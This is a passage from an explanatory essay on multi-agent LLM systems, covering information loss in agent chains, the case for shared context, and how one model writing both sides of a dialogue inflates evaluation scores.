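The formal models in the earlier sections omit these channels. The byte-for-byte test can't detect them either, because they arise on the server after the program has sent its request. They are unlikely to matter for two judges scoring reports, since the program normally reads only B's text. They matter more when the calls belong to customers who must not learn about each other.

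### What a divided system loses

Separation has a drawback even when it works perfectly. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that a network of agents with no new evidence can't make better decisions, on average, than one ideal decision-maker who sees everything the network sees. This is because the single decision-maker could do the same computation on that evidence as the network, including any random choices.

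The loss comes from what the messages between agents leave out. Let T be the correct answer, E the evidence and M the message that reaches the final agent. If the final agent reports probabilities, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer, then the smallest possible increase in the average penalty is

```
I(T; E | M)
```

This conditional mutual information measures how much more the evidence would reveal about the correct answer to someone who already has the message. It is zero if the message preserves everything relevant, however short the message is.

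Losses add up along a chain. In the earlier example of three successive summaries, each of which preserved the difference between a low and a high score 90% of the time, the first step loses 0.47 bits, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12.

Ao and colleagues tested chains of agents on 200 four-option questions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly when it saw the question directly. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, compared with 25% for guessing. A sensible design would produce smaller drops. In the three-agent chain, the first agent was told to analyze the question without answering it, and the later agents never saw the question or its options, although code could have sent the question to every agent.

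The form of the message also made a large difference. On 50 questions, three-agent chains were right 58.1% of the time when they passed ordinary prose and 75.2% when they passed a probability for each option. New evidence helped most, with a lookup tool raising one agent's accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7% on questions about fictional entities. For the report with invented sources, a tool that looks up each source is likely to help more than another judge that rereads the text.

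Withholding A's score from B is compatible with the theorem. An ideal judge would ignore a randomly chosen score because it carries no information about the report, but the real judges in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues did not ignore it. Withholding such a score loses no information. A genuine score does carry information about the correct answer, but code can still use it in the final decision by combining it with B's score after B has answered.

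### The case for sharing context

The drawbacks of separation are clearest when the parts of a job have to fit together. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a request for a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Sending both subagents the original request may not prevent this mismatch, because earlier turns of the conversation can affect how to interpret the request.

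Even if both subagents understand the request, they may choose different visual styles. Yan concludes that actions carry implicit decisions and that agents should share their full histories, not just individual messages. He recommends a single continuous agent by default. For very long jobs, a separate model can compress the history into key details and decisions, though he says this is hard to get right.

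Yan gives examples but no measurements, and he was writing about the agents of mid-2025. His argument also concerns work that has to be consistent, whereas two judges' scores don't have to match. A judge that inherits the writer's implicit decisions may overlook what is wrong with them. Yan notes that Claude Code's subagents at the time mostly answered well-defined questions that didn't require the main agent's full context. As mentioned earlier, separation can also make a system less safe, because a component that sees only part of a job may not recognise that the whole is harmful.

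### One author for both sides of a conversation

Shared context can also make a system look more capable than it is. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) simulated social situations in two ways. In one, a single model was given both characters' private goals and wrote the whole dialogue. In the other, each of two model instances played one character and was given only that character's goal. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

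The single author got higher scores, and human readers found its dialogues more natural. When the characters bargained over a purchase, 94% of its dialogues ended in a deal, compared with 30% for the separate agents. In another task, two strangers had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The single author first mentioned the friend's name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for the separate agents. The single author had both lists of friends, so its characters could appear to guess the name almost at once.

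Access to the other side's goal explains only part of the difference. In a third version, two agents played the characters, but each could see the other's private information. They did about as well as the single author at finding the friend, but much worse at bargaining. A model that writes both sides may steer the story toward agreement. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the single author's dialogues and then separated the characters again, the deal rate rose to 93%, probably because the model had learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate.

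Newer models may well do better when goals are private. But if a company tests a negotiating assistant by having one model write both the assistant's and the customer's lines, that model still has access to the customer's secrets when it writes for the assistant. The lower score from separate calls would better predict how the assistant will do with real customers.
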